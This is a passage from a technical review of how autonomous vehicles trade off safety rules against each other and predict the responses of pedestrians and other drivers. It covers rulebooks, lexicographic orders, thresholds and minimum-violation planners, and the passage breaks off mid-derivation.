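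*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the encounter as a series of such choices, made as the two sides approach each other. A later review, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022), concludes that AVs may need to maintain a credible threat of hitting people, or at least of imposing some smaller penalty on them. In the example above, the car would have to keep going at least once in two million encounters.

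A regulator is very unlikely to approve software that deliberately hits someone, however rarely. A milder penalty, such as sounding the horn, is easier to defend. Some of the threat also exists even if nobody programs it. At 30 mph, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, so anyone who steps out closer than that is in danger.

### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

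The evidence is mixed on whether pedestrians take more risks in front of AVs. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a survey of 493 people in Australia, who reported a greater intention to cross in risky situations in front of AVs than in front of human drivers. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) put 36 people in a virtual-reality game and found that the players jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles. But *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* cites other studies in which people were less likely to cross in front of a car they recognised as autonomous. Surveys and virtual streets also leave out the risk of injury, which is what a pedestrian's decision to cross depends on in real traffic.

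*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a physical vehicle. The researchers used when people gave way to estimate how bad they considered a collision, and the best fit was only as bad as a three-second delay. People value their safety more than that. More likely, they didn't expect the vehicle to hit them, because a human operator had a legally required emergency stop. The operator used it three times, and each time the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. This fits the theory that people push harder when they feel sure the vehicle will stop.

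Without such assurance, most people wait for proof that the car will yield. In the experiment in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), over 90% of participants who crossed in front of a yielding AV waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. On average they set off when it was about seven metres away, or nearly ten metres when it displayed a moving pedestrian symbol to show that it was yielding. A reputation for yielding evidently wasn't enough for them, which makes sense if q has to be as low as one in two million.

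Drivers responded strongly to how a car behaved in a simulator study by Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*. Fifty people drove through a junction with yield signs and met an AV that matched its speed to theirs, so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the AV always yielded, one never did, and one decided using a model trained on encounters between human drivers. The published counts give these shares of trials in which the human went first:

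| AV's behaviour | AV had right of way | Human had right of way | Right of way unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Responds to the driver | 45% | 69% | 60% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 6% |

The car that always yielded lost its turn in nearly three-quarters of the trials where it had priority, while the car that never yielded went first in almost all the trials where the human did. The responsive car did better than either, but it still took the human's turn about three times in ten. These figures partly reflect how the researchers programmed the cars, and a short session can't show whether drivers would learn over months to push in front of a particular company's vehicles.

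People have exploited the cars' caution on public roads, but there is no good measure of how often this happens. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo with three passengers inside, punching its windows and threatening to kill the passengers. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the company wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing beside it, and that the passengers were stuck for about six minutes. Waymo called such incidents rare. In September, a video showed a man hiding behind a lamp post and repeatedly jumping out in front of a Tesla Cybercab to make it brake, according to Autovisie's *Tesla Cybercab vs. kinderachtige idioot*. A limit based on what reasonable people do gives a car little guidance about someone who wants to stop it.

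Robotaxis don't always yield, either. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos in a week that failed to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software uses signs such as forward motion to predict whether a pedestrian means to cross, and may also decide not to stop if cars in the next lane don't, as Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* reports. Fowler had taken one step off the kerb and then paused to see what the car would do, so it was reasonable to predict that he wouldn't walk on. He argues that the law requires the car to stop anyway. Treating his hesitation as a sign that he wasn't crossing also meant that the car went first because he was being careful.

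### Planning for other people's responses

A conventional planner treats its forecast p as fixed and looks for the trajectory τ with the lowest cost J(τ, p). In interaction-aware planning, the forecast depends on the trajectory the car chooses, so the planner minimises J(τ, p(τ)).

Suppose an AV needs a 40-metre gap to join a lane where every gap is 35 metres. If its forecast assumes that other drivers won't respond to it, no gap becomes long enough. If the planner allows for the driver behind slowing by 1 m/s² when the AV signals and moves towards the line, the predicted gap reaches 40 metres in about three seconds. Human drivers seem to rely on such responses. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) cites work by Kita showing that a game-theoretic model explains human merging better than a fixed minimum gap does.

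The planner needs a model of how the other driver decides. In a leader–follower model (a Stackelberg game), the AV moves first and the human responds. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a planner of this type that also acts to learn about the other driver. For instance, the car might edge towards the line to see whether the driver behind makes room. In a Nash model, both sides decide at the same time. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this approach for AVs among human drivers. "Generalized" means that each driver's options also depend on the others' choices, since two cars can't occupy the same space.

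Neither model fits all traffic. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 12,000 interactions from six sets of recorded traffic and identified when each driver's speed departed from what the road alone would explain. Two changes within 0.4 seconds of each other counted as simultaneous. In one of the datasets, 59% of merges were simultaneous and 37% had a clear order, while for vehicles on crossing paths the figures were 44% and 49%. Where there was an order, it usually stayed the same throughout the encounter, as a leader–follower model assumes. But the driver who changed speed second wasn't always measurably responding to the first. The method also relies on speed, so it misses any earlier wave or flash of the headlights that settled who would go first.

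It is also hard to specify what other people want. A planner that overestimates how much drivers dislike braking will wait too long, and one that underestimates it will push in front of them. Broaddus and colleagues avoid having to specify drivers' goals by fitting a model that predicts a driver's acceleration directly from the recent positions of both cars, without assuming that the driver pursues any goal optimally. In one scenario, their model had drivers brake when a yielding or responsive AV crossed close in front of them, but accelerate when the AV never yielded, because the AV would soon be out of the way. A planner trained only on encounters with yielding or responsive AVs would have predicted the wrong response to one that never yielded.

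A limit like the one in RSS can keep such errors from doing much harm. In the merge, the AV may count on the driver behind to make room, but it shouldn't cross the line until the gap is long enough for that driver to brake safely. If the driver speeds up instead, the AV stays in its own lane and tries the next gap, although on a short slip road it may have to stop at the end and wait.

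## How can an order of priority among rules be written down?

The merging AV stays in its lane when the driver behind speeds up, because its developer ranked keeping a safe gap above making progress. A planner can act on this priority, or any other, only if the developer writes it in a form a computer can calculate with.

The developer can use weights, a strict ranking, or a rulebook that ranks some pairs of rules and leaves others open.

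### Adding up the costs

The score that Kochdumper and Bak use to choose between routes is a weighted sum of two penalties. With n rules, the planner minimises

J(τ) = w₁r₁(τ) + w₂r₂(τ) + … + wₙrₙ(τ)

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) lists several benchmarks for AV planners, including CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM, that combine collision avoidance, clearance, progress and comfort in this way.

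Weights set how far an AV will break one rule to avoid breaking another. Suppose passing a cyclist too closely adds a penalty of 1,000 points, and each second of delay adds one point for every vehicle held up. If five vehicles would be stuck behind the cyclist for 50 seconds, waiting adds 250 points and the AV stays back. If 25 vehicles would be stuck, waiting adds 1,250 points and the AV passes too closely, although the cyclist is in the same danger as before. If the developer raised the first weight to 100,000, the AV would hold up those 25 vehicles for more than an hour to avoid passing the cyclist even one centimetre too close.

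Weights can reproduce a strict ranking of rules when each rule is either broken or not. Chang and colleagues score a drive by its "error value", to which each broken rule adds 2^m points, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules ranked one above another, the points are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more than breaking the other three together. This method ignores how badly the car broke a rule, so driving slightly over the speed limit adds as many points as driving far over it.

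If the measure is graded, no finite weight gives a rule absolute priority. A planner that puts a weight w on the probability p of a collision will accept the risk whenever w × p is smaller than what it gains on other rules. Accepting some risk is also what allows the car to drive at all, because driving always carries some chance of a collision.

### Ranking the rules strictly

A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match. The planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and uses the next rule only if they tie. If leaving cyclists enough room ranks above keeping traffic moving, the planner will wait behind a cyclist rather than pass too closely, however long the queue behind it grows.

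But two trajectories almost never tie on a graded measure. Suppose the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision. A trip to the shops adds perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and staying parked adds none. Staying parked therefore ranks higher under the strict order, whatever the passenger's reason for travelling, and a car that followed the order literally would never move. Even if it had to move, it would crawl, because each reduction in speed lowers the risk a little further. The rules about traffic law, progress and comfort would hardly ever affect a decision.

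A strict order also causes trouble among lower-priority rules. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A strict order that put staying on the correct side above comfort would make the car drive through the puddle even on an empty road, where many human drivers would go round it.

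### Thresholds and tolerances

One remedy is to ignore risks below a set level. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each violation measure with the amount by which its risk exceeds a threshold:

r_risk(τ) = max{ρ(τ) − γ, 0}

Here ρ is the risk that trajectory τ breaks the rule, and γ is the largest risk the developer will accept. The developer chooses how to calculate ρ, for instance as the average violation or the worst possible one. All trajectories with a risk of γ or less score zero, so they tie on this rule and are ranked by the next one.

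In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) towards a group of people on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, and the next is to keep to the lane. Traffic flow and comfort come below these and are not ranked against each other.

| What the car does | Chance of hitting someone | Speed of impact | Lower rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and lane | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
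| Slows gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 13 m/s | Traffic flow |
| Brakes to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | None | – | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keeps its speed but moves 1 metre out of its lane | None | – | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times likelier, because some people take it as an invitation to cross.

With a threshold of zero, the car brakes to a stop, and on a busy street it would stop for every group of pedestrians. If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car drives on as most people would. If the developer rejects that risk but lets the car leave its lane by a metre, the car moves over. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every choice of threshold and risk measure.

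Some of those choices lead to strange results. If the developer judges each option by its worst outcome and accepts impacts of up to 14 m/s, slowing gently passes the top rule and keeping speed fails it. The car therefore slows gently, even though this makes a collision ten times more likely. The list of rules also affects the result. None of the four rules here prohibits hitting oncoming vehicles, so moving over may look safer than it is. Wongpiromsarn based the example on a crash in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen onto the road.

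The probabilities are illustrative, and a real threshold would have to be far lower, because a large fleet passes many such groups every day.

Thresholds let the car move, but the planner then ignores any safety gain beyond the threshold. With the 0.1% limit, it would accept a 0.09% chance of hitting someone to make the ride slightly smoother. Just above the limit, the strict order still applies, so cutting the risk from 0.11% to 0.10% justifies any amount of delay. The developer also has to decide how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable so that the car can get anywhere, which is the kind of trade-off a strict ranking was meant to rule out. Any car that moves involves that trade-off, but with a threshold, the accepted risk is an explicit number that a regulator can read.

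Thresholds also simplify the planner's task in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026). If some trajectories meet a rule's threshold, the planner keeps those and discards the rest. It has to minimise the risk for a rule only if no remaining trajectory can meet that rule's threshold.

A tolerance is a margin measured relative to another option instead of a fixed limit. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses a tolerance to search for good routes more than 100 times faster than exact methods. With a tolerance of 100%, a route that is up to twice as bad as another on a rule counts as good enough. In the paper's example, one route scores 1.9, 2 and 2 on three rules and another scores 1 on each. The second is better on every rule, but under the tolerance each counts as at least as good as the other.

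That may be acceptable in a search that has to be fast, but it is a poor fix for the car that never moves. If staying parked carries no risk, twice that risk is still zero, so every trip still counts as too dangerous.

Margins of this kind can also make preferences circular. Suppose a planner moves on to the next rule, delay, whenever two risks are within a factor of two of each other.

| Option | Risk of collision, per million | Delay |
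|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 s |
| B | 1.5 | 20 s |
| C | 2.25 | 10 s |

It ranks B above A and C above B, because in each pair the risks are close and the higher-ranked option has the shorter delay. But it ranks A above C, because C's risk is more than double A's, so every option ranks below another. Wongpiromsarn proves that a fixed threshold, which applies the same limit to every option, never produces such a cycle.

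### What a rulebook is

Censi and colleagues' rulebook consists of a finite set of rules, each with a violation measure, and an order of priority among them. One rule may rank above another, as avoiding a collision ranks above using the turn signal correctly. Two rules may also rank equally, or the rulebook may leave them unranked relative to each other. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an unranked pair.

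The order among rules induces an order among trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if,

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks worse than y does, x does better on a more important rule. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the rulebook doesn't rank them.

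The lexicographic order and the weighted sum are both special cases of a rulebook. Ranking the rules in a single line gives the lexicographic order, while ranking them all equally gives a weighted sum once the developer adds them together. A rulebook can therefore rank safety strictly at the top and use weights among comfort rules at the bottom, where trading one against another does little harm.

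### The blocked lane as a rulebook

The definition explains the ranking in Censi and colleagues' obstacle example from the first section. They use four rules:

- **Blockage (β):** 1 if the obstacle stops the car, 0 otherwise.
- **Lane keeping (λ):** 1 if the car crosses the lane boundary, 0 otherwise.
- **Clearance (κ):** 1 if the car comes closer to the obstacle than a set distance, 0 otherwise.
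- **Path length (α):** the length of the trajectory.

Blockage ranks at the top and path length at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance both sit between them, unranked against each other. The four trajectories score as follows:

| Trajectory | β | λ | κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: passes close, inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
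| c: crosses the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: crosses the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Trajectory c does worse than a on lane keeping and path length but better on blockage, which ranks above both, so c is strictly better than a. By the same reasoning, b and d are also better than a. Trajectories c and d differ only in path length, on which c does better, so c is better than d.

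Trajectories b and c tie on blockage, the only rule ranked above either clearance or lane keeping. Trajectory b does worse than c on clearance, and c does worse than b on lane keeping, so neither is at least as good as the other. The rulebook therefore leaves them unranked, and b and d are unranked for the same reason. A planner may choose b or c, but never a or d, because c is better than both.

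One more priority, between lane keeping and clearance, completes the order. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. The reverse ranking gives c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, using a graded clearance measure, and its planner produced the two different paths.

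The results can be extreme. In the first section's example, the AV has 20 centimetres between it and the van if it stays inside its lane. If lane keeping comes first, the AV would pass 20 centimetres from the van's door rather than cross the line by even one centimetre. If clearance comes first and the required distance is one metre, it would cross the line by 80 centimetres to get the full metre. A human driver might settle for something in between, which a weighted sum can also produce. If the sum squares both violations and weights them equally, the AV crosses the line by 40 centimetres and passes 60 centimetres from the van.

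A rulebook can also fail because its measures leave out something relevant. The blockage measure here is either 0 or 1 and ignores how long the car has waited, so the clearance-first version would send an AV in California across a double yellow line as soon as it met the van. A measure that stayed at 0 for the first two minutes would make the AV wait first.

### Adding to a rulebook without undoing it

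Censi and colleagues treat the unranked pairs as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. For that to work, a manufacturer must be able to add detail without reversing what the regulator decided. They allow three operations:

1. **Priority refinement** adds a priority between rules that had none, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
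2. **Rule aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one. The new measure can be a weighted sum with positive weights, or any other function that rises whenever one of the old measures rises.
3. **Rule augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Their theorem guarantees that if the original rulebook ranks x strictly better than y, the rulebook produced by any of these operations does too. Only comparisons that were open or tied can change. In the blocked-lane example, no sequence of these operations could make stopping behind the obstacle better than crossing the line.

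Wongpiromsarn adds that a developer can always refine a rulebook until its rules form a single ranking, and that the best trajectory under the refined version is also optimal under the original. A planner can therefore work with a strict order even if the regulator publishes a partial one. But two manufacturers can complete the same rulebook differently, one putting lane keeping first and the other clearance. Both would comply with the rulebook, but when passing the van, the first manufacturer's car would stay in its lane and the second's would cross the line.

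The theorem preserves old preferences even when they ought to change. Suppose the blocked-lane rulebook left out oncoming cyclists. A rule against hitting them belongs at the top, so that waiting ranks above crossing the line in front of one. Augmentation allows a new rule only at the bottom, where the blockage rule would outrank it. The developer therefore has to put the new rule at the top, give up the theorem's guarantee, and recheck the affected comparisons.

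Aggregating rules within a rank means weighting them against each other again. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car had to change lanes before a junction, but a stopped vehicle was in the way. They combined a penalty for changing lanes near the junction with a penalty for turning sharply, and the planner's path depended on the weight they gave the sharp-turn penalty.

Writing the order gets harder as the number of rules grows. In 2019 nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules, which make 105 pairs. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules, or 19,900 pairs. They planned to sort the rules into about a dozen groups and rank those, which leaves 66 pairs of groups. Chang and colleagues also rank groups. They sort 19 rules, for which they count more than 10³⁵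 possible orders, into seven groups so that a developer can, for example, move all the comfort rules at once.

### Crashes the car would cause and crashes others would cause

Almost everyone would put avoiding collisions at the top of the order, but the top is harder to write down for cases where the car can't avoid all of them. Censi and colleagues simulated such a case on a road with left-hand traffic. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. One was correctly in the opposite lane, and the other was in the car's own lane, driving against the direction of traffic. The researchers limited braking to 3.5 m/s², at which the car needs 12.9 metres to stop, so it was going to hit one of them.

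In the first version, a single rule covered all collisions and measured the car's speed on impact. The planner steered the car away from a wrong-way vehicle in its lane and into a vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more distance to brake. In the second version, the researchers split the rule in two and made avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault a higher priority than avoiding those someone else would cause. The planner then kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

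The second choice has some merit. The driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong, and swerving would have moved the harm from the person who created the danger to that driver. A car that holds its lane is also easier for others to predict.

But a strict order makes fault count for more than any amount of harm. The car would accept a 15 m/s crash caused by someone else rather than a 1 m/s bump that would be its own fault. The people hurt in the faster crash may include the AV's passengers, or a child who ran into the road. The car would also have to judge fault in a fraction of a second, when courts may take months to do so. And the developer has a financial interest in this order, since it minimises the crashes the developer has to pay for.

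The example from Censi and colleagues ranks crashes by responsibility, but it does not fully capture Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), although they write that it does. RSS also defines who is responsible, through its minimum distances and right-of-way rules, and a rulebook has to get that definition from elsewhere.

People seem to care who caused a violation. Chang and colleagues examined a scene in which several pedestrians walked close to the car. Their default rulebook ranked an evasive manoeuvre, such as a lane change, above staying on course because it kept more distance. Most people who compared videos of the scene wanted the car to stay on course, and Chang and colleagues suggest this was because the pedestrians had come close to the car. This result gives some support for including responsibility, but the scene involved clearance, not a crash.

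A developer could put the severity of a crash first and use fault to decide between crashes of similar severity. The rule would need a threshold or a few broad bands of impact speed, because two exact speeds will almost never be equal. The experiment's dilemma also arose largely because of its limit on braking. If the car had braked at 8 m/s², it would have stopped in under six metres and hit neither vehicle.

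### Do people agree with the written order?

In 2021, researchers at Motional tested a rulebook against human judgement. They showed people pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same scene in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The 65 participants, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. The car broke four rules per drive on average and broke none in only about 4% of drives, so most of the choices were between imperfect drives.

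Experts had written the rulebook without seeing the judgements. Its 14 rules put avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles. The rulebook left 118 of the pairs unranked, and for those the researchers used a small decision tree trained on the judgements. They also trained other models to predict people's choices from the same violation measures. One of these, logistic regression, amounts to a weighted sum whose weights come from the data.

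Chang and colleagues later tested their own rulebook on the same judgements, a public dataset called Reasonable Crowd. They put safety-critical rules first, then rules about keeping to the road, then three groups of rules covering safety margins and predictability. They left out the rules on progress and comfort, which rank lowest, because the dataset didn't support them.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd's preference |
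|---|---|
| Motional's rulebook, with a decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum with learned weights | 79.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook after tuning its distances and other parameters | 81.8% |
| Random forest, a more flexible learned model | 82.3% |
| A typical (median) individual | 84.1% |

The models' margins of error are around two or three percentage points, so these results don't show that either form predicts people's preferences better. The methods differ more in the mistakes they make. In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 people preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook ranked the two videos the same way, but the weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. A rulebook that puts avoiding pedestrian collisions first can't make that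 mistake, while a model with learned weights can make it and still score well overall.

The rulebook has its own characteristic mistake, which comes from enforcing a higher rule however small the violation. In another pair, the car either strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road or passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. All 14 people who judged the pair preferred the car to stray slightly. The rulebook chose the close pass because staying on the correct side ranked higher. The researchers suggested ignoring violations of the higher rule below a threshold that could be learned from data.

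It is harder to say how much of the remaining disagreement matters. Chang and colleagues attribute a significant part of their 20% gap to differences between people. There is evidence for this, since Motional's rulebook matched the crowd's choice on only 57% of the pairs where people were split 60–40 or closer. But it also differed from the crowd on about 13% of the pairs where more than nine in ten people made the same choice, and differences of opinion can't explain much of that.

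When Chang and colleagues fitted a separate order of the groups to each scene, keeping safety-critical rules on top, agreement rose to 86%. No reordering of their groups could do better on these data, so the rest of the gap must have other causes, such as how the rules measure violations. Chang and colleagues also changed one definition so that only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, had to be on the correct side of the road. This reversed the rulebook's choice in 69 pairs and cut agreement by two percentage points, with the order of priority unchanged.

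The test used only sunny scenes without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users didn't react to the car. Viewers can't feel hard braking in a video, and some of the videos didn't clearly show whether the car had hit anything. The results show what people watching from outside find reasonable, which may differ from what the law requires or what keeps people safe.

### How driving software scored

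Chang and colleagues also used their rulebook to grade two driving programs in a simulator. One followed a given path using simple handwritten control, and the other had learned to drive by trial and error. Both programs drove through 200 common traffic scenes and 27 near-accidents, which the researchers had reconstructed from AV collision reports filed in California. The researchers ran each scene 30 times, while a search program varied details such as speeds and distances to provoke violations. The error value here runs from 0, if the car breaks no rules, to 1, if it breaks them all.

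| Scenes | Program | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Path follower | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| | Learned driver | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Path follower | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| | Learned driver | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | Path follower | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| | Learned driver | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accidents, with vulnerable road users | Path follower | 98.0% | 0.265 |
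| | Learned driver | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The share of runs with a violation is of little use by itself, because a single minor violation counts and the search was designed to find failures. The error value is more informative. In near-accidents between vehicles, both programs broke at least one rule in almost every run, but the path follower's average error value was nearly twice the learned driver's. Since the weight of a rule grows quickly with the number of rules below it, the path follower must have broken important rules more often. In the common scenes, the learned driver did slightly worse than the path follower. Both programs are much simpler than the software in a commercial robotaxi, so the scores don't indicate how well robotaxis drive.

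An order of priority can separate failures that a simple count of violations would rate equally. In two runs of the same scene, the car was going straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turned left across its path. In the first run, the car failed to yield and hit the other vehicle, breaking the rules on collisions, clearance in front and time to collision. In the second, it swerved and missed, but left its lane, crossed onto the wrong side and went off the road. Each run broke three rules, but the swerve is the lesser failure under an order that puts collisions at the top.

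## How does a car act on an order of priority while it drives?

A moving car has to find a good trajectory among infinitely many, often within a tenth of a second, whereas a program that grades a finished drive has no such time limit.

### Searching a graph of possible moves

Minimum-violation planning means reaching a destination while breaking the rules as little as possible, with the most important rules counted first. Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, described an algorithm that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time. It worked on a simplified world with a finite number of positions. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended the idea to a car that moves continuously:

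1. The planner picks a random position and heading, and links it to nearby ones if the car can drive between them without hitting an obstacle.
2. It gives each link a list of scores, one for each rank of rules, for what the car would break by driving along it.
3. It adds up the lists along each path and compares the totals lexicographically. Travel time breaks ties.
4. It keeps the best path found so far to each point, adds another random point, and repeats.

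The researchers ranked staying off the pavement first and not crossing a solid centre line second. The third rank combined driving on the correct side with not crossing a dotted line. In one simulated scene, after about 15 seconds the planner had a path with scores of (0, 2, 48.1), meaning that it crossed a solid line twice. After about five minutes it had found one with scores of (0, 1, 25.2). In another scene, a longer search cut the third-rank score from 28.3 to 1.6, but the new path took more than twice as long to drive as the shortest path with no rules. A strict order allows such a detour because travel time ranks below every rule.

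The group also ran the planner on a driverless golf cart in Singapore, and the cart went round a stalled car at about 10 km/h. To make the planner fast enough, they discarded the parts of the graph that the cart could no longer reach and ended the search once the best path had nearly stopped improving.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of search needs violations that add up link by link along a path, such as seconds spent on the wrong side of the road. The smallest gap to a cyclist doesn't qualify, because it can't be found by adding up the gaps on each link.

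Some minimum-violation planning effectively uses weights instead of a strict order. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) gave each rule a reward and looked for the plan with the highest total.

### Relaxing one group of rules at a time

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses control barrier functions instead of a graph. These functions turn each rule into a limit on how the car may steer, accelerate and brake at each moment.

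Let b be the margin by which the car keeps a rule, such as its distance from a pedestrian minus the required distance. The car complies as long as b is zero or more. The method requires

db/dt ≥ −α·b

where db/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the developer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 m/s and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 m/s. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a car that starts with some margin and always satisfies the inequality never breaks the rule. Braking changes the car's speed first and the margin only afterwards, so Xiao and colleagues apply the same idea in several stages, until the inequality contains something the car controls directly.

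At any given moment, these inequalities are linear in the controls. The planner can therefore find the smoothest permitted control by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The planner then works through the groups of rules:

1. It tries to drive the whole stretch while keeping every rule.
2. If at some moment no control satisfies all the inequalities, it starts again with the lowest-ranked group relaxed. A relaxed rule has the inequality db/dt ≥ −α·b − δ, and the planner pays a penalty that grows with the square of δ.
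3. If that fails too, it relaxes the second-lowest group alone, then the two lowest together, and so on up the order.
4. It stops at the first combination that works for the whole stretch.

The limits on the car's own acceleration and steering are never relaxed. The car still obeys a rule in a relaxed group if that rule's δ stays at zero throughout.

Each quadratic program usually took less than 0.01 seconds. A five-second plan in steps of 0.1 seconds needs 50 of them, so a single attempt usually takes less than half a second. With six groups, there are 64 combinations to try in the worst case, although several processors could share the work.

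Xiao and colleagues tested the method with eight rules in three simulated scenes. The scores below run from 0 for full compliance to 1.

| Scene | Result under the order of priority | Result after the researchers also relaxed lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| A moving vehicle, a parked one and a pedestrian | Slows down: minimum speed 0.539 | – |
| A moving vehicle, two parked ones and two pedestrians | Slows down: minimum speed 0.646 | Leaves its lane: lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
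| A moving vehicle, a parked one and two pedestrians, one of them just out of the parked vehicle | Stops behind the parked vehicle, breaking only the minimum speed | Leaves its lane and passes: lane keeping 0.058, minimum speed 0.359 |

The third scene resembles the blocked lane in the first section. Waiting broke only the lowest-ranked rule, so the car stopped. Xiao and colleagues thought this might be undesirable and manually relaxed the lane-keeping rule so the car could get past.

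The method can also relax rules more than it needs to. Each quadratic program covers only the present moment, so the car may drive into a position where the next program has no solution, even though braking earlier would have satisfied every rule.

### Ranked penalties in a single calculation

A faster approach is to put every rule into one calculation and penalize violations of the important ones heavily. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (July 2026) do this in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their controller plans three seconds ahead in 30 steps, carries out the first step, and plans again a tenth of a second later.

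Each rule takes the form

g ≤ s, with s ≥ 0

where g measures how far the car is over the rule's limit and s is a slack variable, the amount of violation that the plan permits. The controller adds ρ·s² to the cost of the plan, with a weight ρ that depends on the rule's tier:

| Tier | Rules | Weight ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoiding collisions, staying within the road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed limit, red lights, following the route | 100,000 |
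| Comfort | Gentle braking, low jerk, low sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Following distance | 1 |

Only the limits on acceleration, steering angle and top speed are hard constraints. Even collision avoidance can be traded off against other rules, and Hajieghrary and colleagues say that the weights favour the higher tiers but don't enforce a strict order. Following distance ranks lowest because their simplified version of the rule reacts to nearby vehicles in every direction, including behind.

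All the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each step, which keeps the calculation small but means that breaking one rule can loosen the others. For example, if the car is three metres beyond its permitted distance from the route, the slack for the regulation tier is already 3, so the car can also exceed the speed limit by 3 m/s (about 7 mph) with no added penalty.

### When a penalty weight reproduces the strict order

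If the AV stays in its lane, it passes 20 centimetres from the parked van, but the developer wants a clearance of one metre. If the AV crosses the line by x metres, it violates the higher-ranked lane-keeping rule by x and the lower-ranked clearance rule by 0.8 − x. A strict order minimises the lane-keeping violation first, so x = 0 and the AV stays in its lane.

With a linear penalty and a weight w on lane keeping, the planner minimises

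J = w·x + (0.8 − x)

Each metre over the line adds w to the total penalty and subtracts 1. If w is greater than 1, the penalty is lowest at x = 0, as under the strict order. If w is less than 1, the AV crosses by the full 80 centimetres.

With squared penalties, the planner minimises

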